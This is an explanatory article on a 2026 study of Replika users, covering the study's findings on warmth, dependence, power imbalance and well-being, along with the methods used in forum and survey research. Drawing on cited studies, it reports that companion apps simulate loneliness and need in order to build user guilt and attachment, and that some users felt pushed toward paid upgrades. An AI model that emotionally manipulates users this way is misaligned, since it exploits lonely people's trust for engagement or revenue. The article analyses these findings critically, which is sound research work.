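# A study of Replika users: intimacy, dependence and well-being with AI companions

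## The study and the app it examined

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. In *Feeling Vulnerable With My AI Companion*, Abboud, Pitardi and Marriott (2026) studied how relationships with these chatbots relate to users' well-being, meaning how well people say their lives and feelings are going. They read 1,131 online posts and surveyed 610 people. They found that a companion's warmth and availability were associated with better well-being, while its emotional abilities and the company's control over it were associated with a sense of unequal power and worse well-being. The paper was published in the peer-reviewed journal *Psychology & Marketing* in November 2026.

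This account of the study relies on press reports and the abstract, which the University of Surrey publishes in its research record. The abstract gives the sample sizes and the direction of each finding, but it does not give figures for the strength of the findings or name the app. Kuletskaya (2026) identified the app as Replika in *Близость по запросу* ("Intimacy on Demand"), a 23 November column for the radio station of the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

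### Replika

Luka launched Replika, its companion app, in 2017. Each user has one lasting character and can talk to it by text, voice or video. Luka has advertised it as "always here to listen and talk, always on your side", so the company sells the same warmth and availability that Abboud and colleagues studied. Ekandjo reviewed 13 earlier studies of the app in *Understanding Human Companionship with Artificial Intelligence* and describes it as the most prominent and most extensively studied AI companion. Some of that research examined a cruder version of the app. According to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, sophisticated large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, were not available when Replika launched, but all the main companion apps now run on them.

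New users start by customising an avatar, assigning it personality traits and choosing its role, such as friend, mentor or romantic partner. They can also type in a backstory, which gives the companion "memories" of a life before the first conversation. The software then keeps a record of what the two have talked about and adapts to the user's preferences, which Ekandjo notes creates a sense of continuity. Other companionship apps offer similar options, and Rauh (2026) lists appearance, gender, age, background story and the character's written "thoughts" among the things users can control.

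Replika sometimes messages users first. Claire Boine, a law researcher who signed up to try the app, recalled in Scientific American that it sent her a message within two minutes: "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?"

Some of the customising is free. When the article first appeared, in May 2025, companion apps with paid options tended to charge 10 to 20 US dollars a month for more control over a companion's looks, traits and sometimes voice. Replika also charges for some kinds of relationship, including partner and spouse. Some users have resented the selling. According to Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, researchers found more than 800 Google Play reviews of Replika that mentioned harassment or other unwanted behaviour, and 11% of these users felt that the program was trying to manipulate them into upgrading to a premium account. These users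 were already complaining about the app, so the figure is weak evidence of how Replika's users in general see the matter. Kuletskaya cites an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that companion apps took in about $150 million in the first quarter alone.

### How common such relationships are

Elon University (2026) published a survey in September in which 27% of US adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social interactions with AI models such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. A third of that group, or about 9% overall, considered the bot a friend. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported on a Gallup survey in 16 countries of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion.

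Such percentages depend heavily on the wording of the question. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports that the independent researcher Walter Pasquarelli found that nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 in a US and British survey had some experience of using chatbots for companionship. Yet fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond or attachment to an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate. People who feel attached are closer to the group whose posts and answers matter for a study of dependence.

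None of these surveys measures how many people use Replika. Luka claims more than 42 million users worldwide, according to Jones in *Seeking romance with a companion chatbot*, but that total may include people who no longer talk to their companions. Scientific American, using companies' own figures, reported that more than half a billion people across the industry had downloaded products such as Replika and the Chinese chatbot Xiaoice, and that tens of millions used them each month. Evidently, most people who download a companion app stop using it, and those who continue are the most likely to write about it in a forum.

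The Elon figures cover general assistants that people use as companions, which is another reason for caution in applying the new study widely. A Replika user has chosen an app that Luka sells as a companion, has given the character a name and a role, and may be paying for the role. Findings about such users may not apply to someone who has drifted into confiding in ChatGPT.

### The earlier study of friendship apps

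Marriott and Pitardi had reached more negative conclusions in earlier research on companion apps. The University of Surrey's press release *Popular AI friendship apps may have negative effects on wellbeing* (19 October 2023) outlines their work on "friendship apps" such as Replika and Mitsuku, another conversational chatbot. The apps provided well-being through a sense of relationship, but some lonely users came to use them addictively. Users who were lonely, feared other people's judgment or felt that the AI was sentient tended to be more addicted to the app.

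Pitardi blamed overuse on the apps' "instant gratification" and the well-being that users felt they got from them. This benefit is also a risk, because a person who feels better after each conversation has a reason to start another. Pitardi concluded that friendship apps "may be doing more harm than good". The release gives little support for its claim that the apps "are creating addictive usage in lonely users", because it includes neither a sample size nor a description of the method. Lonely people might equally be the ones who use such apps most, regardless of how the apps affect them.

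The two researchers returned to the question with Abboud in the same journal three years later. In 2023 they had treated heavy reliance on a companion as an addiction, but the 2026 paper describes at least one form of reliance as a "positive" dependence associated with better well-being. The press release refers to people "in vulnerable situations", who bring their loneliness to the app, whereas Abboud and colleagues ask how vulnerability emerges within the relationship. On that view, the companion's design and the company's conduct could be causes of vulnerability, alongside the user's own circumstances.

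The two studies do not obviously contradict each other. A user could feel better for having a companion and still use it too much. The same behaviour might also look like addiction on one questionnaire and like a comforting attachment on another, and neither the abstract nor the press release gives enough detail to rule that out.

### How the researchers worked

Abboud and colleagues began with a netnography, a method in which researchers closely read what the members of a community write online and sort it into themes. Kuletskaya reports that they used posts about Replika from Reddit, a site of discussion forums. Her column mentions more than 1,000 "discussions", while the abstract lists 1,131 posts. One Reddit discussion can contain dozens of posts, so the two units are not interchangeable, and the count of posts is the one to use.

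A survey followed. Kuletskaya rounds the number of respondents to 600 and describes them as Americans who talk to Replika companions. If this description is right, the results only compare Replika users with each other, so they cannot show whether people with a companion are better or worse off than people without one.

Few earlier studies of the app had combined methods in this way. Of the 13 that Ekandjo reviewed, all from information systems, seven were qualitative, five were quantitative, and only one combined interviews with a survey. Seven of the 13 used material that users had posted themselves, such as app reviews and forum discussions. Such posts can show what users worry about and how they describe it, but a few hundred complaints do not establish how common a worry is or what is associated with it. A questionnaire lets researchers ask every participant the same questions, though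 it has its own limits.

### The four findings

The researchers interpret both sets of material through interdependence theory, a theory of relationships in which each partner's results depend on what the other does. Their abstract contains four findings:

1. A companion's warmth and availability create a "positive" dependence. In the theory, dependence is how much worse off a person would be with the best alternative to the relationship.
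2. This dependence softens vulnerability, the user's sense that the relationship could harm them and that they could not prevent it. It also improves well-being.
3. The companion's emotional abilities and the company's control over it increase the perceived power imbalance, a state in which one side depends on the relationship much more than the other does. Company control is the developer's power to change, restrict, charge for or end a companion.
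4. The perceived imbalance increases vulnerability and lowers well-being.

The abstract uses "positive" in two senses, which can mislead a quick reader. In the harmful chain, the imbalance is "positively influencing vulnerability" in the statistical sense, meaning that it makes users feel more exposed. Calling dependence "positive" is a judgment that it does the user good.

Words such as "create" and "influencing" also imply causation, which the design cannot easily support. The abstract mentions one survey and no follow-up, and a survey that questions each person once cannot show which of two things came first. Users may describe their companion as warm because they already feel well. It is safer to read the four findings as associations among the people who answered.

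Both chains can apply to the same person. The abstract doesn't separate good apps from bad ones or contented users from unhappy ones, and the researchers write that users experience "dilemmas" within these relationships. Someone may value a companion for being there at three in the morning and, for much the same reason, be uneasy that Luka could alter it within hours. Ekandjo found a related concern in the earlier literature, that users may feel they are dealing directly with the AI when the provider in fact governs the relationship.

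The finding on emotional abilities is harder to understand, since a companion that seems to recognise feelings, and to have some, might be expected to give more comfort. An earlier study may help explain it. Linnea Laestadius, a public-health researcher, and her colleagues examined nearly 600 Reddit posts that Replika users wrote between 2017 and 2021. Many users praised the app for making them feel less alone, as Scientific American reports, but many also found it unsettling when the companion told them that it felt lonely and missed them. Some felt guilty that they could not give it the attention it seemed to want. Displays of emotion can evidently distress users as well as comfort them. It is not clear from the abstract whether Abboud and colleagues meant such displays or the companion's skill at reading the user's feelings.

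### The abstract and the Kommersant report

The press account differs from the abstract on this point. Kuletskaya writes that the more caring and emotionally responsive the bot seemed, the higher users rated their own well-being. "Caring" matches the warmth in the abstract well enough, but "emotionally responsive" is closer to the emotional abilities, which Abboud and colleagues consider harmful and list among the things that make users feel the imbalance of power.

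The column may be using the phrase loosely to mean warmth. But a friendly manner differs from an ability to detect and answer feelings, and a developer could strengthen either without the other. A developer who relied on the column would make the companion more responsive to emotion and expect happier users, but the abstract associates that change with more vulnerability and lower well-being.

Kuletskaya also merges two causal chains that are separate in the abstract. In the abstract, the bot's warmth and availability lessen users' vulnerability, while its emotional abilities and the company's control increase it. In the column, users' anxiety that they cannot control the relationship grows alongside the benefits, as though a caring bot caused both. The column does give a vivid example of company control, in which developers adjust something and the virtual friend starts to answer drily.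 The company treats this as a technical step, but some users experience it as practically a break-up. Replika users had experienced a similar change in 2023, but Kuletskaya does not say whether the example comes from the posts in the study.

The column is more careful in one respect, since it reports that higher ratings of the bot went with higher ratings of well-being without saying which caused the other. The abstract deserves more weight on the findings because the researchers wrote it. The column is the only source for the use of Reddit and the respondents' nationality, and nothing in the abstract conflicts with it.

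## Dependence and power in a relationship with a company's product

Abboud and colleagues use interdependence theory, which the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley set out in *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959). According to Machia, in the handbook *Interdependence, Interaction, and Close Relationships*, researchers have since extended the theory to subjects such as attachment and stress, but its core has not changed. Thibaut and Kelley had relations between people in mind, but with an AI companion, one partner is a product that a company can alter.

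### Satisfaction, dependence and power

The theory starts from a person's outcomes (O), the rewards of a relationship minus its costs. A Replika user's rewards might include comfort and the feeling that someone is listening, while the costs might include the subscription and the time spent. People judge their outcomes against two standards. The comparison level (CL) is what they expect from a relationship, given their own past and what they see of other people's relationships. The comparison level for alternatives (CLalt) is the best outcome they could get elsewhere, including from being alone. This gives two formulas:

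- Satisfaction = O − CL
- Dependence = O − CLalt

Someone can therefore be unhappy in a relationship and still depend on it, because the alternatives look worse. Research on power has dealt almost exclusively with alternatives and much less with expectations, according to *Comparison processes in social exchange networks* (2010).

Thibaut and Kelley defined power as one partner's ability to affect the quality of the other's outcomes, as Simpson, Farrell and colleagues (2015) explain in *Power and Social Influence in Relationships*. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) equated A's power over B with B's dependence on A. The power imbalance is then one side's dependence minus the other's, and Emerson cites Thibaut and Kelley for this difference.

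University of Connecticut's *Interdependence* gives the example of Mary, who is new in town and wants company, and Abe, who already has plenty of people to talk to and go bowling with. Mary may go out with Abe without liking him much, and may even pay his way. Abe has power over her even if he doesn't know it. Likewise, a company can have power over its lonely users without knowing which ones they are.

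### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A Replika user gets an outcome of 8 from her companion, expects 5, and could get 3 from the best alternative, perhaps a rival app with no information about her. One subscriber hardly matters to Luka, so the company's dependence on her is 0.1.

| Situation | O | CL | CLalt | Satisfaction | Her dependence | Power imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
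| At the start | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4.9 |
| An update makes the companion worse | 4 | 5 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| She gains a good friend, with no update | 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Both happen | 4 | 5 | 7 | −1 | −3 | She leaves |

After the update she is dissatisfied, but she stays because staying is still one point better than leaving. Her expectation may not remain at 5, since people adjust their expectations to recent experience. If a good year with the companion had raised it to 7, her satisfaction after the update would be −3.

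The update reduces her dependence, even though the company has just used its power over her, because dependence measures how far Luka could lower her outcome before she would do better to leave. That margin was 5 points before the update and 1 point after it. A researcher who calculated her dependence a week later would find a small imbalance just when she might feel most exposed.

With the friend in her life, she enjoys the companion as much as before, as long as the friendship does not raise her expectations, but she has much less to lose. If the update came now, she would leave. However, the friend is an alternative only to the extent that the friend provides what the companion did.

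The two middle rows have the same dependence, although one describes a disappointed user with nowhere better to go and the other a contented user with a friend. Dependence alone is therefore a poor measure of how someone is doing. The last column needs some caution because it subtracts a company's interest from a person's, and no single scale measures both. It is still clear that the user would lose a great deal if the relationship ended and the company would lose very little.

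### How well the theory fits a chatbot

The equations assume that both parties have something to gain or lose. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that AI companions have no needs, vulnerabilities or desires, so only the user can be harmed emotionally. If they are right, the chatbot has nothing to gain or lose, and its dependence on the user is zero or meaningless.

Simpson and colleagues connect the theory to the "principle of least interest", under which the partner who would lose least from a break-up tends to make the important decisions. By this principle, a Replika character should be extremely powerful because it has nothing at stake, yet it has no better partner available and cannot hold out for one.

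The company fits the theory more easily, because Emerson let an "actor" be a person or a group, and Luka has something to gain from its users. Its power resembles what Thibaut and Kelley called fate control, in which one side determines the other's outcomes whatever the other does. Muldoon and Parke note that developers can change a character's appearance and personality, or add new charges, without the user's consent. This control is limited because a user can delete the app, but that option is worth less to her the more she depends on the companion.

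The companion itself has at most a milder form of power, behaviour control, which makes one choice more rewarding than another, as when an affectionate message draws a user back to the app. Simpson and colleagues write that happy couples rely mostly on behaviour control. A Replika user might experience only behaviour control for months before learning from an update that the company already had fate control.

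Some users keep their relationship with the AI separate from their relationship with the company. For *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations*, Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of apps such as Replika and Character.AI about privacy, and distinguished a "horizontal" relation with the AI from a "vertical" one with the platform. Many of the participants distrusted the platform's policies but still trusted the AI as a partner, according to Community Data Science Collective's *When AI Feels Like a Confidant*. The sample is too small to establish how common this is.

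Other users blend the two. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments about companions on general-purpose chatbots. People combined beliefs about their companion's own agency with beliefs about the autonomy the platform allowed it. This makes the survey of Replika users harder to interpret, since a respondent who reports unequal power may be thinking of the character, of Luka or of both. Abboud and colleagues call the company a "third party", which is how it looks from inside the relationship, but on a strict reading of the theory it may be the only party with power over the user.

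Emerson describes four ways an unbalanced relation can become more balanced. The weaker side can want the benefit less or find it elsewhere, and a Replika user could do either of these alone. The stronger side can come to want more from the weaker side, or it can lose its own alternatives, typically because the weaker parties form a coalition. Subscribers would have more power over Luka as a group, because the company can replace one who cancels but would struggle to replace half of them at once.

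Emerson separates all four from "cost reduction", in which the weaker side changes its values so that giving way hurts less. A user who persuades herself that she prefers the new, blander companion may well feel better. A well-being questionnaire would show the improvement, but the company would have as much power over her as before.

### What vulnerability means

*How generative AI companions alleviate situational vulnerability and enhance consumer well-being* (Gamal Elkattan, Ekroos and colleagues, 2026) defines consumer vulnerability as a changing state in which people are open to harm because they lack access to or control over resources, and so cannot function properly in the marketplace. It varies in breadth (the number of factors involved, such as low income, age or disability) and depth (the severity of their effects). Situational vulnerability is temporary and comes from circumstances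 such as illness, money trouble or isolation.

Abboud and colleagues study vulnerability that emerges inside the relationship, which their survey can record only as users perceive it. Studies can seem to disagree when they measure different kinds of vulnerability. Suppose a widower's companion gets him through the evenings. He is less vulnerable to loneliness but more vulnerable to decisions by Luka, the company that makes Replika. One researcher could report that the companion relieved his vulnerability and another that it created some, and both would be right.

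The company's control over the companion closely fits the consumer definition of vulnerability, because the companion is a resource that the user can access but has little control over. She can be vulnerable in this sense without feeling vulnerable, so a survey that asked about her feelings would not detect it.

Vulnerability concerns what might happen later, but early empirical work on interdependence focused on interactions in the moment. Machia describes newer research by Baker, McNulty, Brady and Montalvo, who also ask how people expect their relationship to change. That question seems well suited to studying users who worry about the next update.

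### Why warmth and emotional skill might have opposite effects

Taken literally, the formulas predict that a companion's warmth and availability make the user more vulnerable if her alternatives stay the same. Both qualities raise her outcome, so her dependence rises by the same amount, and so does the company's power over her. In the invented example, raising the outcome from 8 to 9 increases the imbalance from 4.9 to 5.9. Abboud and colleagues, however, associate dependence on a warm companion with less vulnerability.

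The most likely explanation is that perceived power differs from actual power. Simpson and colleagues caution that it is unclear how accurately people perceive power in their own relationships, and that relying heavily on self-reports may have hidden some of what happens in them. A warm companion could make its user feel safer while giving her more to lose. The finding may accurately describe how users feel and still be a poor measure of how vulnerable they are.

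The study did not establish a reason for the contrast between warmth and emotional ability, so the explanation here is interpretation. Machia writes that depending on others makes people vulnerable, particularly when those others are not caring or responsive. Warmth looks like goodwill, so it may reassure a user that the companion will not act against her. Emotional ability does not imply goodwill. A companion that can tell when someone is lonely could use that moment to console her or to offer a paid upgrade. She cannot read the companion in return, and its behaviour control becomes more effective the better it reads her.

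A companion's displays of emotion may add a sense of obligation. Muldoon and Parke write that developers design companions to simulate vulnerability in order to build intimacy. For a user who believes in the feelings, a companion that says it is lonely makes the relationship more demanding and harder to leave. The guilt that some Replika users expressed on Reddit is consistent with this, as is the link that the University of Surrey reported in 2023 between perceived sentience and addiction, but neither finding tests it. To do so, researchers would have to vary warmth and perceptiveness separately, giving some people a warm but obtuse companion and others a perceptive but cool one, and then ask both groups who seemed to be in charge.

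### Profit from loneliness or relief from it

Muldoon and Parke think the imbalance of power is built into the business. They describe an "engagement–wellbeing paradox", in which developers can profit from prolonging the loneliness they promise to cure. Their term "cruel companionship" adapts the literary theorist Lauren Berlant's "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that promises happiness but hinders it.

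They propose three mechanisms, which can easily be stated in terms of interdependence theory. Constant affirmation makes the companion more rewarding and so raises O. Developers alone control the companion, which gives them power over that reward. People who substitute the companion for human company may also stop practising the skills that friendship requires, which would lower CLalt. The last claim is the most serious, because dependence would then grow even if the companion never improved.

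As evidence of intent, Muldoon and Parke reproduce Replika advertisements from 2022 and 2025 and accuse Luka of targeting lonely men and people with childhood trauma. They also cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about $0.03 per hour of use through subscriptions and that advertising could increase this fivefold. The payment model affects their argument because a subscriber pays the same fee whether she chats for ten minutes or five hours. The company therefore mainly needs her not to cancel, whereas with advertising it would earn money from each additional hour.

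*Cruel companionship* is theoretical and contains no new data. An incentive to prolong loneliness does not show that companions do prolong it, and Muldoon and Parke accept that these dynamics do not affect every user and that a service people value can partly serve both the company and its users. They also rely repeatedly on Marriott and Pitardi's earlier study for the link between loneliness and addiction. Marriott and Pitardi also co-wrote the 2026 study, so its agreement with *Cruel companionship* is not fully independent support.

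Gamal Elkattan and colleagues start with the benefits users report. They collected app-store reviews and Reddit posts about Replika, Character AI, Anima, Kindroid and Chai, and kept 521,651 of them. Using a language model they had trained for the task, they identified expressions of loneliness, anxiety, depression or crisis in 4,125, or about 0.8%. They then examined which topics were associated with statements of relief, such as "reduced my anxiety".

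Help with coping, such as breathing exercises during a panic attack, had the strongest association with relief (a coefficient of 0.433 in the full model), followed by availability (0.269) and humour (0.259). The availability result agrees with Abboud and colleagues. Social presence, the sense of dealing with a real person, had a slight negative association with relief (−0.055), as did social interactivity (−0.073). These results modestly support the idea that human-like qualities are not what comforts people, though neither measure is the same as emotional ability.

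The result for coping is probably inflated because the coping topic overlaps with the measure of relief, which it supposedly explains. "Anxiety", "depression" and "help" are among the most typical words for both. The link from relief to general well-being is far weaker. Gamal Elkattan and colleagues call their model's ability to tell reviews that mention well-being from those that don't "relatively strong", but it scored 0.514 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. They acknowledge that reviewers select themselves, that reviews overrepresent extreme opinions and that the results are correlational.

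Either side could cite one review in Gamal Elkattan and colleagues' data: "I can't afford it, but I need it." The writer evidently gets something valuable from the app and has no comparable alternative, which is how Thibaut and Kelley defined dependence. Complaints about subscriptions were associated with slightly more relief (0.055). Gamal Elkattan and colleagues suggest that users consider such problems minor compared with the benefits. It is at least as plausible that the people an app helps most also mind most about losing access to it.

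The two accounts also cover different time spans. Gamal Elkattan and colleagues define relief as momentary, while Muldoon and Parke are concerned with effects over months or years. A companion could ease someone's loneliness every evening and still leave her with fewer friends at the end of the year. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to ask the same users, several months apart, whom else they could turn to.

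## How to read Reddit posts and a survey of users

Abboud and colleagues studied forum posts before they surveyed users. Posts show which subjects users raise unprompted, and a questionnaire can then measure those subjects in a larger group. Marriott and Pitardi (2023) used the same order in *One is the loneliest number… Two can be as bad as one*. Their study of friendship apps, which the University of Surrey publicised, is a useful guide to this kind of research.

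### From a forum to a list of themes

The marketing scholar Robert Kozinets developed netnography in 1995 to study Star Trek fans online. Some netnographers join the conversations they study, but Marriott and Pitardi only observed.

The choice of forum determines much of what a study finds. Marriott and Pitardi chose r/replika, a Reddit forum with about 68,000 members, because many members regularly posted about their companions. Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues, in *I tell him everything that I do*, used the same forum to study privacy and harm, partly because most Reddit users have pseudonyms and may write more freely. Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which covers relationships with any chatbot. There, 36.7% of posts mentioned ChatGPT or another OpenAI system as the companion, and only 1.6% mentioned Replika. Replika users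 may simply gather elsewhere, so reading only that forum could make Replika seem less important than it is.

Forum rules also affect what researchers find. Moderators of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI ban discussion of whether AI is sentient, so researchers can learn little from posts there about users' belief that it is, which Marriott and Pitardi linked to addiction.

Researchers then collect posts, usually the newest or the most popular. Marriott and Pitardi collected 321 of the newest posts between October and December 2022, with an average of 12 replies each. Henriksen and colleagues collected 1,993 posts in May 2024, about half new posts from 2024 and half top posts from 2023. Luka restricted erotic role-play in February 2023, after Marriott and Pitardi had stopped collecting, and the later sample contains many complaints about it. None of Marriott and Pitardi's four themes is about the company,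 while one of the six in the later study is "Role of Luka". The timing probably explains part of the difference, though Henriksen and colleagues were also looking for harms. The dates of the 1,131 posts in the new study also matter, because company control will look more important in posts written just after an unpopular update.

The next step is coding, which means attaching short labels, or codes, to passages. One of Henriksen's team read 11 random posts and their comments and drew up a first list of codes. Two coders then took 50 posts each and refined the list. They stopped when further posts produced no new codes, a point known as saturation. By then the team had covered 111 posts and 4,401 comments and had 25 main codes with 151 sub-codes. They dropped the codes unrelated to privacy or safety and grouped the rest into themes.

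Saturation, the point at which reading more posts seems to add no new themes, is a judgment, and it is better evidence about common subjects than rare ones. If one post in a hundred mentions a certain harm, a random sample of 111 posts has about a one-in-three chance of containing no mention of it.

To check that coding does not depend on who does it, two people code the same material separately and compare the results. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement beyond what chance would produce:

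κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

As an invented example, suppose two coders each apply a label to 20% of passages. They would agree on 68% of passages by chance (4% where both apply it and 64% where neither does). If they agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.72.

Henriksen and colleagues got a kappa of 0.719 on their first check. They discussed their disagreements, revised the codes and got 0.805 on the second. Each check covered only two posts with their comments, so a single person coded nearly all the material. Marriott and Pitardi had two researchers code everything and consulted a third when they disagreed, but do not give a kappa. Even a high kappa shows only that the coders used the labels consistently, because two people can misread a post in the same way.

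Researchers have to protect the people they quote. Searching for an exact quotation can reveal the account that posted it, and posts about companions often describe sex or mental illness. Henriksen and colleagues removed usernames, reworded quotations while preserving their meaning, and kept the full dataset private. Pataranutaporn and colleagues consider public forums to carry no expectation of privacy, so they quote posts at length and plan to publish an anonymised dataset. Open data makes it easier for others to check the coding, but the more cautious approach seems right for material this personal. Quotations in studies that take this approach may not contain the users' own words.

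### What posts can show

Netnography is good for finding out what matters to users, including things a researcher would not think to ask about. Members of r/replika, for instance, use the term "Post Update Blues" for what happens to a companion after an update. Someone who wrote a questionnaire without reading the forum might leave updates out.

After reading the posts, Marriott and Pitardi interviewed 21 users. They identified four themes: AI friends made people feel less alone, were always there, had no mind and told users what they wanted to hear, and could be addictive. They then turned these themes into variables for their survey. Users had praised their companions' constant availability, and some thought it might be addictive, but in the survey availability had no detectable direct link to the well-being people gained from the app and was associated with slightly less addiction. People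 can describe an experience accurately and still be wrong about its cause, so it makes sense to follow a netnography with a survey.

Reddit posts cannot show how common an experience is among Replika users. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Frictionless Love* that r/replika has 81,000 members, about one for every 500 users that Luka claims, and many members of any forum never post. They acknowledge that their data may over-represent people who are especially engaged or have had extreme experiences. Percentages in such studies are also usually percentages of posts, not users, so one unhappy user who writes twenty posts can be counted twenty times.

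### Three Reddit studies compared

The three studies below differ enormously in size. As the number of posts grows, software takes over more of the reading.

| Study | Posts analysed | Who sorted them | Check on the sorting | One finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henriksen and colleagues | 111, plus 4,401 comments, from r/replika | Two researchers | Kappa of 0.719, then 0.805 | Users felt betrayed or abandoned when a companion changed unexpectedly |
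| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | 1,506 from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI | Language models, with researchers reviewing the themes | Agreement of about 0.5 between two models | 10.2% of posts described a relationship that began unintentionally, and 6.5% one that the user had sought |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 248,830 from seven communities | A language model | Human ratings of small samples | Signs of disruption to daily life were most frequent with companions acting as coaches (25%) |

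Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected the top-ranked posts and used software to group those with similar meanings. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, suggested titles for the groups and then classified each post on 19 questions, such as how the relationship began and what harms the user reported. When a second model repeated the classification, the two agreed only moderately. On questions that allowed several answers, about half of the labels that either model applied were applied by both. Another model could therefore have produced noticeably different percentages.

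The researchers conclude that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally", but only 16.7% of the posts said how the relationship began. About four in ten of those described a companion the user had deliberately sought, so intentional beginnings were not rare among them. The summary also describes 72.1% of users as single, but that figure includes every post that did not mention a human partner. With any percentage from a forum study, it is worth checking how the researchers counted posts that did not mention the subject.

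Agarwal and colleagues searched Reddit with five phrases, such as "AI companion" and "virtual partner", and found 70 communities. They kept the seven that had at least 6,000 members and contained first-hand accounts of social relationships with chatbots. More than 155,000 of the posts they collected came from r/replika. They then used a language model to search all the posts for exchanges in which a user expressed a need and a companion responded, and it found 8,207. Since one post can contain several exchanges, under 4% of the posts contributed to the findings.

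The model also labelled benefits, harms and signs of addiction, and some of the results are odd. One user sent a companion a picture of a burrito and ended up blushing and distracted at work. The researchers use this cheerful post as an example of a benefit, a harm and two signs of addiction. The model was 80% accurate on signs of addiction when compared with expert labels, so it could apply the researchers' definitions fairly well, but being distracted at work once is weak evidence of addiction. Agarwal and colleagues do state that their labels are not clinical diagnoses.

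Collecting more posts reduces random error and makes rare experiences easier to find, but it doesn't correct for the fact that people who post are not typical users. For studying change, the dates on posts may be more useful than their number, because researchers can compare what the same people wrote before and after they started using an AI companion, as Yuan and colleagues have done.

### From answers to scores

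To measure an idea in a survey, researchers write several statements about it, ask people how far they agree with each on a numbered scale, and combine the answers into a score. Marriott and Pitardi used five statements for warmth, including "I feel that my AI friend is warm". They used Cronbach's alpha to check whether answers to the statements in each set rose and fell together. An alpha of 1 means perfect consistency, and their scales scored between 0.778 and 0.953, which is good. They also removed five statements after testing whether any overlapped with other scales.

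A scale can be consistent without measuring what its name suggests. One statement on the addiction scale was "Not chatting to my AI friend is something I worry about". Someone could agree because they used the app compulsively or because they had few people to talk to. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies that did not establish either true psychological attachment to chatbots and robots or a distinct behavioural addiction.

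The scale for fear of judgment is a clearer case. In the interviews, users said they confided in an AI friend because human friends might judge them, but the sample statement in the survey is "I worry about how my AI friend evaluates me". The scale therefore appears to measure fear of the chatbot's opinion, which is nearly the opposite of what the interviewees described. Scores on this scale had the strongest link to addiction of anything in the study (0.456).

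"Well-being" also had a narrow meaning. The sample statement, "After chatting to my AI friend I feel more confident", is about what the user gets from the app, so a person could agree with it and still be miserable most of the time. The wording of the new study's questions on vulnerability and well-being matters just as much.

The survey's results also depend on who answered it. Marriott and Pitardi recruited through Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys, and received 600 responses from US users within two hours. They excluded 28 people who failed an attention check, leaving 572. Everyone on Prolific has chosen to join, and the places went to those who responded first, so this was not the simple random sampling they describe. Only 220 of the respondents mainly used Replika. Another 93 used Woebot or Wysa, which offer a form of therapy.

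### Path models and indirect effects

A path model is a set of arrows between scores, with a number, called a coefficient, on each arrow. Researchers decide where the arrows go, usually from theory, and software estimates the coefficients from how people's scores vary together. Researchers normally report coefficients in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A coefficient of 0.5 from warmth to dependence means that, among people who are alike on everything else with an arrow into dependence, those who rate their companion one standard deviation warmer score half a standard deviation higher on dependence, on average.

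An indirect effect is the effect one variable has on another through one or more variables between them. Its size is the product of the coefficients along that path. The coefficients in this table are invented, but their signs follow the findings of Abboud and colleagues.

| Starting point | First step | Second step | Third step | Indirect effect on well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | To dependence: 0.5 | To vulnerability: −0.3 | To well-being: −0.4 | 0.5 × −0.3 × −0.4 = +0.06 |
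| Emotional abilities | To power imbalance: 0.4 | To vulnerability: 0.5 | To well-being: −0.4 | 0.4 × 0.5 × −0.4 = −0.08 |

If a user rates her companion one standard deviation warmer than average, her dependence is 0.5 higher, so her vulnerability is 0.15 lower and her well-being is 0.06 higher. Two negative numbers produce this positive result because warmth goes with less vulnerability, which is harmful. If she instead rates the companion's emotional abilities one standard deviation above average, her perceived power imbalance is 0.4 higher, her vulnerability is 0.2 higher and her well-being is 0.08 lower.

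The same companion can be linked to both higher and lower well-being. If a user rates it one standard deviation above average on both warmth and emotional abilities, the combined result is −0.02, or almost nothing. A researcher who only asked whether people had a "good" companion might find no link with well-being and conclude that companions made no difference, when two real effects were nearly cancelling out. The combined result also varies between users, and is +0.12 for someone whose companion is two standard deviations warmer than average but has average emotional abilities.

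These effects are small because each step reduces them. If well-being had a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale, an effect of 0.06 would be about an eighth of a point. That could be too small for most users to notice, even if the finding is statistically convincing.

In Marriott and Pitardi's model, for example, the path from the strength of a user's relationship with the AI to well-being had a coefficient of 0.719, and the path from well-being to addiction had a coefficient of 0.191. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.14. In this model, people with a stronger relationship feel more benefit from the app, and people who feel more benefit are somewhat more addicted to it. The direct path from relationship to addiction was 0.126, which was not statistically significant.

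The sample size limits how precise these numbers can be. For a weak correlation, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of people. With 610 people, the margin is about 0.08, so if the measured correlation is 0.10, the true one could plausibly be from 0.02 to 0.18. In a subgroup of half the respondents, the margin would be about 0.11.

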